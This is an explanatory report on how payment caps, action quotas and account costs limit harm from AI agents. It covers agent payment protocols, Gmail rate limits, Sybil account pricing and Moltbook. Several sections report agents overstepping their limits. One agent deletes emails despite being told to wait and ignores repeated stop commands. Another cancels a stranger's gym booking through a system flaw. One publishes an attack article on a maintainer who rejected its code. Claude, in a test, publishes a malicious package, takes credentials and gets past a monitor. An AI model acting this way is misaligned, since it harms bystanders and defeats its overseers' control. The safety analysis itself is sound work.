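According to the September 2025 version of OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the buyer's card details to the shop's payment processor with an allowance that specifies a maximum amount, one shop, one checkout and an expiry time. The processor returns a single-use token that stands in for the card, and OpenAI passes it to the shop to complete the purchase. The sample request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* sets the maximum at $100. The payment processor Adyen accepts an allowance with the same fields.

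This cap prevents a shop from charging more than the buyer agreed to or charging the card again later. It doesn't limit the agent's total spending, because each purchase the buyer approves gets a new allowance. If an operator automated the approvals and the agent bought something for $100 every minute, the allowances wouldn't stop it from spending $6,000 an hour.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can also limit the total. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may do. If the user is present, they approve the finished purchase. Otherwise they sign an open mandate with conditions, and the agent later fills in the details and signs with its own key. The payment credential provider, and the card network if there is one, must then check the payment against the conditions. The shop checks whether the agent may buy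 these goods.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines three conditions that concern amounts and repetition:

- An amount range sets the largest single payment.
- A budget sets the largest total under one mandate.
- A recurrence rule sets how often the agent may use the mandate and, optionally, how many times.

In AP2's worked example, the user allows a payment of up to $200 to one named shop within an hour, and the agent pays $199. If the user instead allowed repeated payments on demand, with no budget and no maximum number of payments, the $200 limit would apply to each payment, not the total.

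Enforcing the budget is harder than checking one amount because somebody has to add up past payments. A user can allow the agent to pay from several sources, such as a card and an Indian bank account. If two companies provide these and don't share their totals, each may let the agent spend the full budget, so a $1,000 budget would allow $2,000. FARIGATE, a small vendor whose software checks AP2 mandates, records budgets and recurrence rules but doesn't enforce them yet, though enforcement is on its roadmap.

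The AP2 specification is also inconsistent about units, which could make a payment cap a hundred times too large, as can happen with advertising budgets. It defines the maximum of an amount range as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. The longer example writes $200 as 20000, and a program that read this number as dollars would allow a payment of $20,000.

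Another weakness is that the agent drafts the mandate. The user has to approve it on a screen that no language model controls, so the agent can't forge the approval. But a hijacked agent could propose a maximum of $2,000 for a $200 purchase, and the user might not look closely, as users of Claude Code often don't. AP2 treats the agent as "a potential attacker", but also relies on it to obey a rule against presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt ended in a rejection. A hijacked agent could ignore that rule, so whoever issues the payment credential has to keep a record of the mandates it has already accepted.

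Visa and Mastercard announced programmes for agent payments in April 2025, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both replace the card number with a token for the agent. In Visa's programme, the cardholder can set a spending limit and other conditions for the agent. The issuing bank can still decline the payment under its own rules, so a high limit for the agent doesn't override a lower one on the card.

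Agents can also pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar. The company that manages the wallet, or a program on the blockchain, can cap how much the agent sends. At Dakota, a company that offers stablecoin payments, each recipient has a separate budget unless the customer sets an overall ceiling. An agent with ten recipients at $100 each could send $1,000 in total, and adding an eleventh at $100 would raise that to $1,100 without anyone changing an existing budget. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a recipient. It treats replacing a recipient as an addition, because the new one starts with an unused budget.

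| Cap | Who sets the amount | Who enforces it | Cumulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's velocity rule | bank | bank | yes, per period |
| EU low-value exemption | law, or a stricter provider | payment provider | yes, until the next authentication |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI, for the purchase the buyer approved | shop's processor | no |
| AP2 amount range | user | credential provider, sometimes the network | no |
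| AP2 budget | user | credential provider, sometimes the network | yes, per mandate |
| Dakota | customer | Dakota | yes, per recipient or overall |

### What a limit on money bounds

A payment limit already has the unit of the loss, so the earlier formula for the number of actions here bounds the direct loss itself. If a card has a limit M in each window of length W, an agent that goes wrong for a time t can lose at most

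direct loss ≤ M × ⌈t/W⌉

and several cards add up. The operator doesn't have to guess what the agent might buy. A firm that is willing to lose $2,000 through an agent's mistakes can give it a card that allows no more than that over the longest time the agent may run unwatched.

A cap on each purchase doesn't limit the total an agent can spend through repeated small purchases. An agent could make a thousand purchases of $5, spending $5,000, without exceeding a limit of $100 per purchase. A cumulative limit of $500 would stop it after 100 purchases, but the owner may still have to send back 100 parcels, and the limit doesn't account for that work.

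Subscriptions get around a cumulative limit in a different way, because most of the spending comes later. An agent that signs up for 40 services at $1 each for the first month spends only $40 up front. If each then costs $15 a month, the owner pays $600 every month, possibly long after switching off the agent. European rules require authentication for the first of a series of equal payments to the same recipient, but not for the rest.

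A second card adds a second limit, though most people have few cards and usually have to identify themselves to get another. The bound is much weaker for criminals with stolen cards. A $50 per-card limit caps each cardholder's loss at $50, but a thief with 1,000 working cards can still take $50,000.

The payment method determines whether money can be recovered. A cardholder can often dispute a charge, so a card limit may overstate the final loss. Stablecoin transfers are usually final once the network confirms them. Mondaq's *Reviewing EU Payments, Crypto-Assets And AI-linked Fraud Trends* says that the speed and irreversibility of crypto transactions increase the harm to consumers, and recommends that firms be able to freeze funds quickly. A freeze would come too late for an agent that makes ten transfers a second, so a low cap is more important for a stablecoin wallet than for a card.

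Instant bank transfers raise a similar difficulty. Under the Council's text, a bank that suspects fraud normally has to contact the payer before it decides. It doesn't have to do this for instant transfers, and it has only ten seconds to report a refusal. The bank therefore has to rely on automated checks, without anyone asking the owner whether the agent was meant to pay.

A purchase can also meet every condition and still be wrong. An agent with a $200 limit may book a $180 flight for the wrong day. The shop and the payment companies have no reason to refuse it. The owner loses at most $180 on that ticket, but a new one may cost $400, and a missed meeting may cost far more. The conditions the user signed could have specified the date, but only if the user thought to include it. The amount spent is also a poor measure of harm to other people. If a misused agent buys a stolen password list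 for $50, the owners of the passwords may lose much more than that. And a limit high enough for a company's ordinary invoices also allows a large transfer obtained by deception.

The Council's text would let payers ask for a refund within eight weeks if the payment went through the shop, the authorisation didn't state the exact amount, and the amount was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. An agent's purchase under a mandate that gives only a price range might qualify, but a wrong purchase at a reasonable price would not.

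### Refusing honest payments

A false decline is a refusal of a payment that the cardholder wanted to make. Strict velocity rules cause more false declines, and because fraud is rare, these can far outnumber the frauds stopped. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and a rule stops 60 of those but also 1% of the honest ones. It refuses 999 honest payments, almost 17 for each fraud it stops. If the average payment is $100 and the bank earns $2 on each, the rule prevents $6,000 in fraud and the bank gives up about $2,000 in fees. The bank gains if it would otherwise have covered the fraud losses, but 999 customers must find another way to pay and some shops lose the sale.

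Agents may trigger such rules more often than people do. If an agent places seven $40 orders for camping equipment at different shops within an hour, the bank would decline the last two under the invented rule of five attempts an hour, although the $280 total is well below $500. A person would probably take more than an hour to place the same orders. An agent service that shops for thousands of customers from the same servers may also look like one device with thousands of cards, a pattern that shops associate with card testing.

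The Agentic Commerce Protocol is meant to prevent that mistake. With each card, OpenAI has to send the processor at least one risk signal, such as a score for card testing, and state whether it authorised the payment, blocked it or sent it for manual review. This gives the processor more information than a server's address, though it has to trust OpenAI's assessment. PayPal, in support of AP2, argued that without a common standard, risk systems would get inconsistent data about agents' purchases and fraud would rise. PayPal handles payments and would benefit from such a standard, but the concern is plausible, since a fraud model trained on people's habits is of little use for judging an agent's.

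European law already bars a provider from using the low-risk exemption from authentication if it notices abnormal spending, an unusual location or unusual information about the payer's device or software. An agent's first purchases may well meet one of these conditions. The payer then has to authenticate, which is a small nuisance for someone at a screen but ends the purchase if the agent is working overnight. The Council's text limits refusals more than requests for authentication, because an unusual payment is not by itself enough reason to suspect fraud. To refuse the sixth payment in an hour, a bank would probably need a rule in its contract or further evidence of fraud.

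It is unclear how often banks decline honest purchases by agents. Some online platforms have barred agents, while others have adjusted their fraud checks and how they handle disputed charges, according to the Solicitors Journal. There is somewhat better evidence that asking a person to approve a payment helps. Payment fraud in the EU and its neighbouring markets came to about €4.2 billion in 2024, according to Mondaq's summary of a report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. According to the summary, strong authentication reduces fraud considerably, but the exemptions from it are a weak point. The €4.2 billion is fraud that providers reported, so it can't be used to work out how much fraud velocity checks stopped or how many honest payments they blocked.

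Operators can reduce the damage from false declines by giving the agent its own card. If the agent makes too many attempts, the bank blocks that card and the owner can still buy groceries with another. The bank can also learn the agent's habits separately from the owner's. However, a new card has no history, so the bank is most likely to find the agent's purchases suspicious in the first weeks.

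## Serious harm from a few permitted actions

Most quotas other than payment caps count actions, so an agent can stay within them and still do serious harm, either through one very damaging action or through actions that no platform counts.

### Emptying an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she agreed. The agent then deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). In its apology, reproduced in aggregoctt's *Meta exec goes viral after AI email assistant deletes her entire inbox*, the agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", so some were archived rather than deleted.

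Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue, quoted by Willison (2026), said the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software summarises the older parts of a conversation to make room for more. She said her instruction to wait was lost in the summary. Her screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

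Gmail's daily limits on sending had no effect because the agent wasn't sending anything. Gmail does limit how fast a program can delete, but not how much it can delete in a day. Google gives each user of a program 6,000 quota units a minute. Moving one message to the trash costs 20 units and deleting it permanently costs 10, so a program can trash 300 messages a minute or permanently delete 600. It can do far more in batches. A batch request costs 50 units and can cover 1,000 messages, according to the software company Nylas, which allows

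6,000 ÷ 50 × 1,000 = 120,000 messages a minute

At these rates, an agent could empty an inbox of 50,000 emails in under three hours one at a time, or in 25 seconds with batch requests. The only daily figure Google gives is 80 million units per program, above which it plans to charge for usage rather than refuse requests. One user can't reach that figure, since 6,000 units a minute comes to 8.64 million a day.

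These are the current numbers. Yue's agent worked under somewhat different ones, because on 1 May 2026 Google changed how much quota it takes to trash a message, according to its *Gmail API release notes*. Under the current numbers, an agent could trash 200 emails in 40 seconds, before Yue could have typed her first question.

### Cancelling a stranger's booking

In August 2026 an Australian man named Andrew, who works in the AI industry, told the broadcaster ABC that he had let an OpenClaw agent running on Claude book his gym classes. The agent found a flaw that let it book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

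The agent had already tried, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. While testing what it could do, it had cancelled the first person's place on the list, which moved Andrew up to third. The booking system didn't check whether customers were cancelling their own reservations or someone else's. Andrew asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it replied "I can't add them back", according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The booking software's developer has not responded to requests for comment, so the details come mainly from Andrew and his agent.

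The agent removed one stranger from a waiting list, and even the strictest quota would have allowed it because it took a single cancellation. The gym needed a rule about whose bookings an account may cancel. A quota on cancellations would have helped only if the agent had also removed the other two people ahead of Andrew, or had cleared whole classes.

A notice from the Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), treats the incident as an example of an agent finding a shortcut that technically achieves a goal. It points out that Andrew had not approved the cancellation and that the agent could not reverse it. The agent also got around the gym's limit on booking ahead, the closest thing to a platform quota in this case, without using a second account.

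### One article about one person

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a small code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent replied with a link to an article it had written and published, in which it accused him of prejudice, Willison reported at the time.

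The agent needed only one publication to do this, and X now allows an unverified account 50 a day. The article's effect depends on who reads it and how long it stays online. jmason.ie (2026) quotes Shambaugh, who thought a person who found the article by searching for his name would be confused, but hoped they would ask him about it or look up the original discussion. He was less sure how another agent would interpret it. For example, an agent that screens job applicants might count the article against him without telling anyone.

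Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that an Ars Technica article on the case also misrepresented him with quotes he had never given, and that the magazine admitted AI had fabricated them.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, the operator kept the agent running for six days after the article appeared and didn't explain why. Stopping it sooner would have prevented further articles but would not have withdrawn this one. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A website's host sees every article, but a limit on the number of articles applies regardless of what they contain.

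### One deceived employee

In business email compromise, a criminal poses by email as someone a company trusts, such as its chief executive or a supplier, and gets an employee to send money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 24,768 complaints of this kind for 2025. A law firm's summary, Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, puts the losses at $3.046 billion. The mean loss per complaint was therefore

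$3,046,000,000 ÷ 24,768 ≈ $123,000

In 2024, 21,442 complaints reported $2.77 billion in losses, a mean of about $129,000 per complaint. The number of complaints rose by 16%, while the mean loss fell by about 5%. A few very large thefts probably raise the mean well above the typical loss, and the figures omit companies that never report a fraud.

At this mean, an account that succeeds at one such fraud every four months still causes an average loss of about $1,000 a day. Google allows a Workspace account to send roughly 240,000 emails over those four months. Any sending quota high enough for ordinary business also allows the few emails a fraud like this may need.

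Caps on the agent's own spending don't help either, because the victim's employee sends the money from the victim's account. Most of the losses went by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop, and a bank's transfer limit has to be high enough to cover the company's ordinary invoices.

People committed this fraud long before they had agents. The FBI first reported AI-related complaints as a separate category in its 2025 figures, which list 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses across all types of fraud, or about $40,000 per complaint. These totals depend on victims noticing that AI was involved, so they may be far too low.

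### One software package

An agent can also harm people it has never contacted if they install something it has published. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how this happened during a test. Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment left the internet open.

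Claude read that the fictional company's employees installed a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It built a malicious package with that name and published it there. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company. The package sent that company's login credentials to Claude, which used them to get into more of the security company's systems.

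In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that all 15 systems probably belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. Ordinary programmers therefore seem to have been unaffected, though the one firm's live database was affected. Anthropic also put more of the blame on the model. It had first thought the incident closer to an operational failure, but now attributes Claude's belief that it was in a simulation to biased reasoning. When Anthropic showed the outputs from the run one at a time to other instances of the same model, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, Claude had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions.

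A limit on uploads would have made no difference, since Claude published only three versions of the package. The harm depended on how many machines installed it, which an upload quota doesn't count. Sign-up checks slowed Claude down much more. It spent some 1,300 of its about 1,881 actions trying to get the email address and phone number it thought it needed to register. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

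### Why tailored messages weaken a quota

Email providers have always set sending limits on the assumption that someone who writes to many people can't write carefully to each of them. A spammer could send the same text to thousands of people, most of whom wouldn't be fooled, or spend 20 minutes writing to one person. An agent can write thousands of emails that each mention the recipient's job, employer and recent purchases.

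Let Q be the quota, m the number of emails that each attempt at deception takes, and p the share of attempts that succeed. Then

expected victims = (Q ÷ m) × p

Suppose that the account may send 2,000 emails a day, that 1 in 10,000 recipients falls for a bulk email and 1 in 50 for a tailored one, and that one email is enough. These success rates are invented. A person who needs 20 minutes for each tailored email can write 24 in an eight-hour day.

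| Sender | Emails a day | Success rate | Expected victims a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, same text to everyone | 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| Person, tailored | 24 | 2% | 0.5 |
| Agent, tailored | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |

A person who writes tailored emails works too slowly to reach the quota. Only the agent has the high success rate and can also use the full quota. To hold it to the same half a victim a day, the provider would have to lower the limit to 24 emails, which is too few for most offices.

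Even if the agent's emails worked only a quarter as often as a person's, it would still deceive 10 people a day, about 20 times as many as the careful human. The number of victims also depends on m. If each attempt takes four emails because the victim writes back with questions, the quota allows only 500 attempts, and the expected number of victims falls from 40 to 10. A quota on messages limits these longer attempts better than a quota on different recipients, which doesn't count follow-up emails.

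Where one success is very costly, the chance of at least one victim matters more than the average. It is

1 − (1 − p)^(Q ÷ m)

With p at 2% and one email per attempt, a quota of 20 emails a day leaves a 33% chance of at least one victim each day and an 87% chance over a five-day working week.

The FBI figures can't show how large p is for tailored messages, because they count complaints and losses rather than emails sent. They suggest that criminals consider the method worthwhile. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* lists personalised conversations among the uses of AI that the FBI found in fraud. The FBI also warned that chatbots can quickly write emails in the style of a chief executive, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). But criminals may use AI because it saves them work rather than because it fools more people,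 and the loss figures can't show which.

### Where counting still works

A quota works well when each action does a little harm and the harm adds up, as with an erring agent's repeated emails. An unwanted reply on X wastes a few seconds of its reader's time, so lowering an account's limit from 2,000 replies to 200 cuts the time it can waste by about 90%.

The same is true of small frauds. Phishing and spoofing, in which criminals impersonate a trusted sender to get passwords or money, drew 191,561 complaints in 2025, more than any other type of crime the FBI lists. Yet phishing was not among the FBI's ten costliest types, the tenth of which caused $282 million in losses, so its mean loss was below about $1,500. That is less than an eightieth of the mean for business email compromise. The FBI may record some thefts that began with phishing under other types, so the true difference could be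 smaller. Still, when losses are this small, a lower quota reduces the total loss roughly in proportion. Google's limit of 500 emails for trial accounts would cut the 40 daily victims in the example to 10.

Quotas help even against costly frauds if success is rare. A criminal who deceives one company per 50,000 emails needs 25 days on one Workspace account, which gives the provider and the recipients time to notice. If tailoring the emails raises the rate to one in 500, the criminal may need only six hours.

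Yue's inbox is another example. Each lost email was probably a small harm, and a daily quota of 50 deletions would have saved most of them. Such a limit would annoy many honest Gmail users, since people delete thousands of messages at once when they clean out an old inbox. Gmail could instead limit only deletions by programs, or only permanent deletions.

### Approval, delay and undo

When a single action can do serious harm, a platform can restrict the kind of action instead of the number. The simplest restriction is to require a person's approval, but the platform or the agent's software has to enforce it. Yue asked the agent to wait for her consent, but her request was only a sentence in its conversation and was lost when the conversation grew too long. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it replayed the package incident with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task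 were in scope. Claude stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder had come three turns earlier.

Even enforced approval depends on people reading what they approve, and users of Claude Code often didn't. It also matters who approves. Rathbun's operator could have read the article before it was published, but a fraudster would approve every email. Against business email compromise, approval is useful when it comes from the victim's side, for example from a second employee who phones the supplier on a known number before the company pays into a new bank account.

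Automated checks can replace some of this attention. According to Anthropic's assessment, the check it uses in Claude Code's Auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it disclosed in July. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the malicious package because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation. Anthropic ran these tests on its own products, and the research organisation METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

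A delay gives people time to object. For example, the planned EU rules would impose a four-hour wait before a higher payment limit takes effect. PyPI could likewise hold back a new package until its own systems had checked it, which would protect ordinary programmers. That check might not have protected the security firm, whose job is to run new packages before anyone else does.

Undo works best for deletions. The commands in Yue's screenshots moved emails to the trash, where users can recover them for 30 days. In Workspace, administrators then have 25 more days to restore them, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. A user can keep this protection by giving the agent a Gmail API permission that lets it trash emails but not permanently delete them. The gym's system let an agent cancel a booking but not restore it, and a restore function would have given the stranger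 the place back. The security firm can replace its stolen credentials, but it can't undo the access Claude already had to its database.

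## Operators who hold many accounts

A per-account quota limits an operator only if accounts are scarce, because an operator who needs more actions can otherwise add accounts. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. On most large social networks, a new account costs a few cents.

### One person under many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes the problem in peer-to-peer systems, where many people's computers store files for each other without a central server. Such a system may keep copies of a file on several computers so that one dishonest participant can't destroy it, but the copies give no protection if all those computers belong to one participant under different names.

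Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, studied whether newcomers to a system could prove that they are distinct by each showing that they have their own resources, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. He proved that a participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest one the system admits can then pass for ten participants. If the system tests newcomers one after another instead of all at once, a single participant can pass for any number, because the same computer can solve each puzzle in turn. If members can admit newcomers by vouching for them, a participant with enough false identities can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that a large system can't realistically prevent participants from posing as many without a central authority that certifies identities.

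Social networks and mail providers are central authorities, but most don't establish who a new user is. They usually send a code to a phone number instead. This resembles Douceur's puzzle, because the newcomer has to control a SIM card at that moment and can then use the card again elsewhere. The platform relies on phone companies to keep numbers scarce. Douceur warned that an apparently unrelated change elsewhere can undermine a check that depends on another organization in this way.

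### The cost of an action

Suppose an account costs c, has a daily quota Q, and survives L days before the platform removes it. It can make at most Q × L actions in that time, so

account cost per action = c / (Q × L)

An operator who wants 10,000 actions a day from accounts with a daily quota of 250 needs 40 accounts at all times. If each account lasts ten days, the operator has to replace four a day. At 10 cents an account, the replacements cost 40 cents a day.

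The best public figures for c come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which its researchers launched in December 2025 with an analysis in *Science* covering the year to July 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the index covers more than 500 platforms in every country. The researchers record the price and stock of phone verifications sold for fake accounts. They identified 17 vendors, kept the ten with the most traffic, and calculate the index from four of these at a time, holding the others in reserve.

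| Platform | Average price of a verification |
|---|---|
| Meta | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

Meta here presumably means Facebook, since the university lists Instagram separately.

Prices differ even more between countries. A verification cost $4.93 on average in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Britain made SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards for verifying accounts, illegal in April 2025, too late to have much effect on that year's average.

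WhatsApp and Telegram accounts cost more because other users can see an account's phone number, and so its country. Someone who wants to pass for a local needs a local number. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of an account rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but the study found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Japan's strict rules therefore probably protect Japanese WhatsApp users better than Japanese Facebook users.

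When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 21%, a price of $0.08 per verification becomes $0.38 per working account if the buyer also pays for the failures. Verification is only part of an account's cost, because the operator also needs internet connections, a model to write the posts, and time to set everything up.

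Ready-made accounts can nevertheless cost less than the average verification. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, found average prices of 1.3 euro cents for an X account and 0.8 cents for an Instagram account, though an account on the Russian network VKontakte cost 71.5 cents. Sellers of the cheaper accounts presumably register them wherever verification is cheapest, while the Cambridge figures average over all countries.

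### What X's quota cut changed

X's limits for unverified accounts now total 250 actions a day. At $0.10 per account, an action costs $0.0004 if the account lasts one day and about $0.00001 if it lasts thirty. The table shows the cost of 10,000 actions, with a hypothetical quota of 25 actions a day for comparison.

| Daily quota | Account lasts 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (before May 2026) | $0.42 | $0.06 | $0.01 |
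| 250 (now) | $4.00 | $0.57 | $0.13 |
| 25 (invented) | $40.00 | $5.71 | $1.33 |

The cut in May 2026 raised the cost of 10,000 posts and replies nearly tenfold, to $4. That is still far less than the $150 that X charges for publishing 10,000 posts through its official API.

Whether $4 deters anyone depends on what the messages earn. If an action earns v on average, buying accounts pays as long as

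c < v × Q × L

If bulk messages have the invented success rate of one in 10,000 and each victim loses $100, v is one cent. The break-even price for an account that lasts a day is then 0.01 × 250 = $2.50. The average price for every platform in the table above is below that, though prices in Japan and Australia are higher. If accounts last 20 days, the break-even price rises to $50, ten times the Japanese price. With tailored messages that fool one person in 50, v is $2, and an account that lasts a single day is worth up to $500 to a swindler.

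### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that had suspended Ash, opened in late January 2026. On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit registrations, so anyone could have registered millions of agents with a short program.

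Moltbook had written limits for each agent. An add-on for Moltbook published on MuleRun, with a version date of 30 January, lists limits of one post every 30 minutes and 50 comments an hour. The comment limit seems to have changed quickly. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) dates a limit of 100 comments a day to 31 January. Implexa's *cp8 moltbook*, another copy of the instructions, lists 50 a day.

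| Limit per agent | One agent, per day | Owner with 88 agents, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 post per 30 minutes | 48 posts | 4,224 posts |
| 50 comments a day | 50 comments | 4,400 comments |
| 100 comments a day | 100 comments | 8,800 comments |
| 50 comments an hour | 1,200 comments | 105,600 comments |

Their quotas allowed the 1.5 million agents to publish a combined 72 million posts a day. The busiest day in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) was 9 February, with 371,085 posts, about 0.5% of that limit. The median agent in the archive posted four times in all, so most agents stayed far below their quota.

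The average of 88 agents per owner is also misleading. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to Moltbook agents, and all but eight of them controlled a single agent. Registering an agent took one request, and a person confirmed it afterwards by email and with a post on X. Many of the 1.5 million registrations were probably never confirmed or used, since only 120,811 agents had posted by 9 March. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms, but one person can hold many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 71% had the default picture and no description, and the median account had no followers. Because Moltbook requires a link to X, an account there costs about as much as an X account, roughly ten cents.

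Other researchers looked for signs of shared control in the agents' behavior. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports at least one sign, such as identical posts, matching hours of activity or numbered names, for 13.7% of 27,270 agents. In one case, 136 agents posted the same command for creating a cryptocurrency token a total of 2,411 times. At one post every 30 minutes, this would have taken a single agent 50 days, but 136 agents could do it in about nine hours. Identical text is weak evidence of a single operator here, though, because anyone who wanted the token probably had to post that command.

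Some agents far exceeded the written limits. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) describes an account that published 6,384 posts in 15 days, almost nine times what one post per 30 minutes allows. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced 32% of all comments in his data to four accounts. They wrote about 118,000 comments on 5 February, when a limit of 100 per account would have allowed 400. If a single operator ran all four, that operator had little need for more accounts because the limit was not holding these ones back.

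Li thinks a single operator ran the four accounts, because when two of them commented on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart. But he also found that their texts varied more than those of ordinary agents, which suggests several operators or deliberately varied instructions. In the following days, their share of comments fell to 0.5%, which he credits to the platform's intervention.

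On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the average number of actions on an agent's first day then fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0, and they attribute this to the rule. The average would probably have fallen anyway, because almost the whole drop was in comments, and the week before included a flood of comments that peaked at 2.2 million in one day. Average first-day posts fell only from 3.8 to 3.6, still above the limit. Moltbook may not have enforced the rule strictly, or the researchers may have counted the first day differently than Moltbook did.

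A low quota for new accounts, if enforced, works against an operator who uses accounts briefly and discards them. Under such a quota, an owner with 88 new agents could publish 264 posts on the first day instead of 4,224. The quota hardly affects accounts that survive, since each agent could still publish 1,395 posts over 30 days, compared with 1,440 without it. Microsoft's lower mail limits for new organisations work the same way, and its organisation-wide limit also prevents an operator from gaining much by adding mailboxes.

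From 25 February, Moltbook also required agents to solve a small mathematical problem before a new post became publicly visible. In the following week, the number of posts per day rose from about 12,200 to 31,600, and the share that Moltbook flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook had relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, which may explain some of the increase. Even so, Douceur's argument suggests that such problems can do little to limit an operator with many accounts. Agents solve them one post at a time with little computation, and the next account can use the same model to solve its own.

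### Buying engagement

Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested how well seven social networks deal with paid manipulation. They created 28 accounts, published 126 posts on non-political subjects, and ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and traced them to 30,011 fake accounts.

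That is about three actions per account. The accounts were probably used for other customers too, but this job took up around 1% of a quota like X's. The price is less certain, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give €252 as the cost of these orders in one place and as the cost of a separate advertising test in another. If €252 was the cost of these orders, each action cost about a quarter of a cent. For the advertising test, they list €121 for 17,442 fake comments, or 0.7 cents each.

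Five weeks after the purchase, they checked how many of the fake accounts still existed. If a platform removes the same share of accounts every day, the proportion s that survives 35 days gives the average remaining life:

L = 35 ÷ (−ln s)

On X, 82% of the accounts were gone, so s is 0.18 and L is about 20 days. The table gives this estimate for each network, along with how much fake engagement was still online after four weeks.

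| Network | Accounts removed after five weeks | Estimated L | Engagement still online |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 11 days | 70% |
| X | 82% | 20 days | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44 days | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 44 days | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 71 days | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 141 days | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | over 2 years | 68% or 83% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. They are also inconsistent about X. Their summary says that about half of the fake accounts there were removed, which would make L about 50 days.

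If L is 20 days and an account costs $0.10, each action on X costs $0.00002. Even if L is 11 days, the shortest in the table, each action costs only about $0.00004.

The networks still did much better than before, removing an average of 50.4% of the accounts, compared with 13% in the 2024 test. If the interval was the same, the average life of an account fell from about 250 days to 50, which makes each action about five times as expensive. The 2025 test included Bluesky for the first time, so the averages don't cover the same set of networks.

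User reports had little effect. When the researchers reported a sample of the remaining fake accounts, no network removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed 2.5%. L therefore depends mostly on how well a platform's own systems detect fake accounts.

### Accounts run by AI

The accounts in this test mostly delivered bulk likes and comments, which don't require a language model. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also built their own system for publishing AI-generated posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the texts, other models made the images and videos, and after the initial setup the system published on every network they tested without human help. They estimate that €10 buys thousands of images, at about half a cent each. That is more than ten times the account cost per post on X, so the content can cost more than the accounts.

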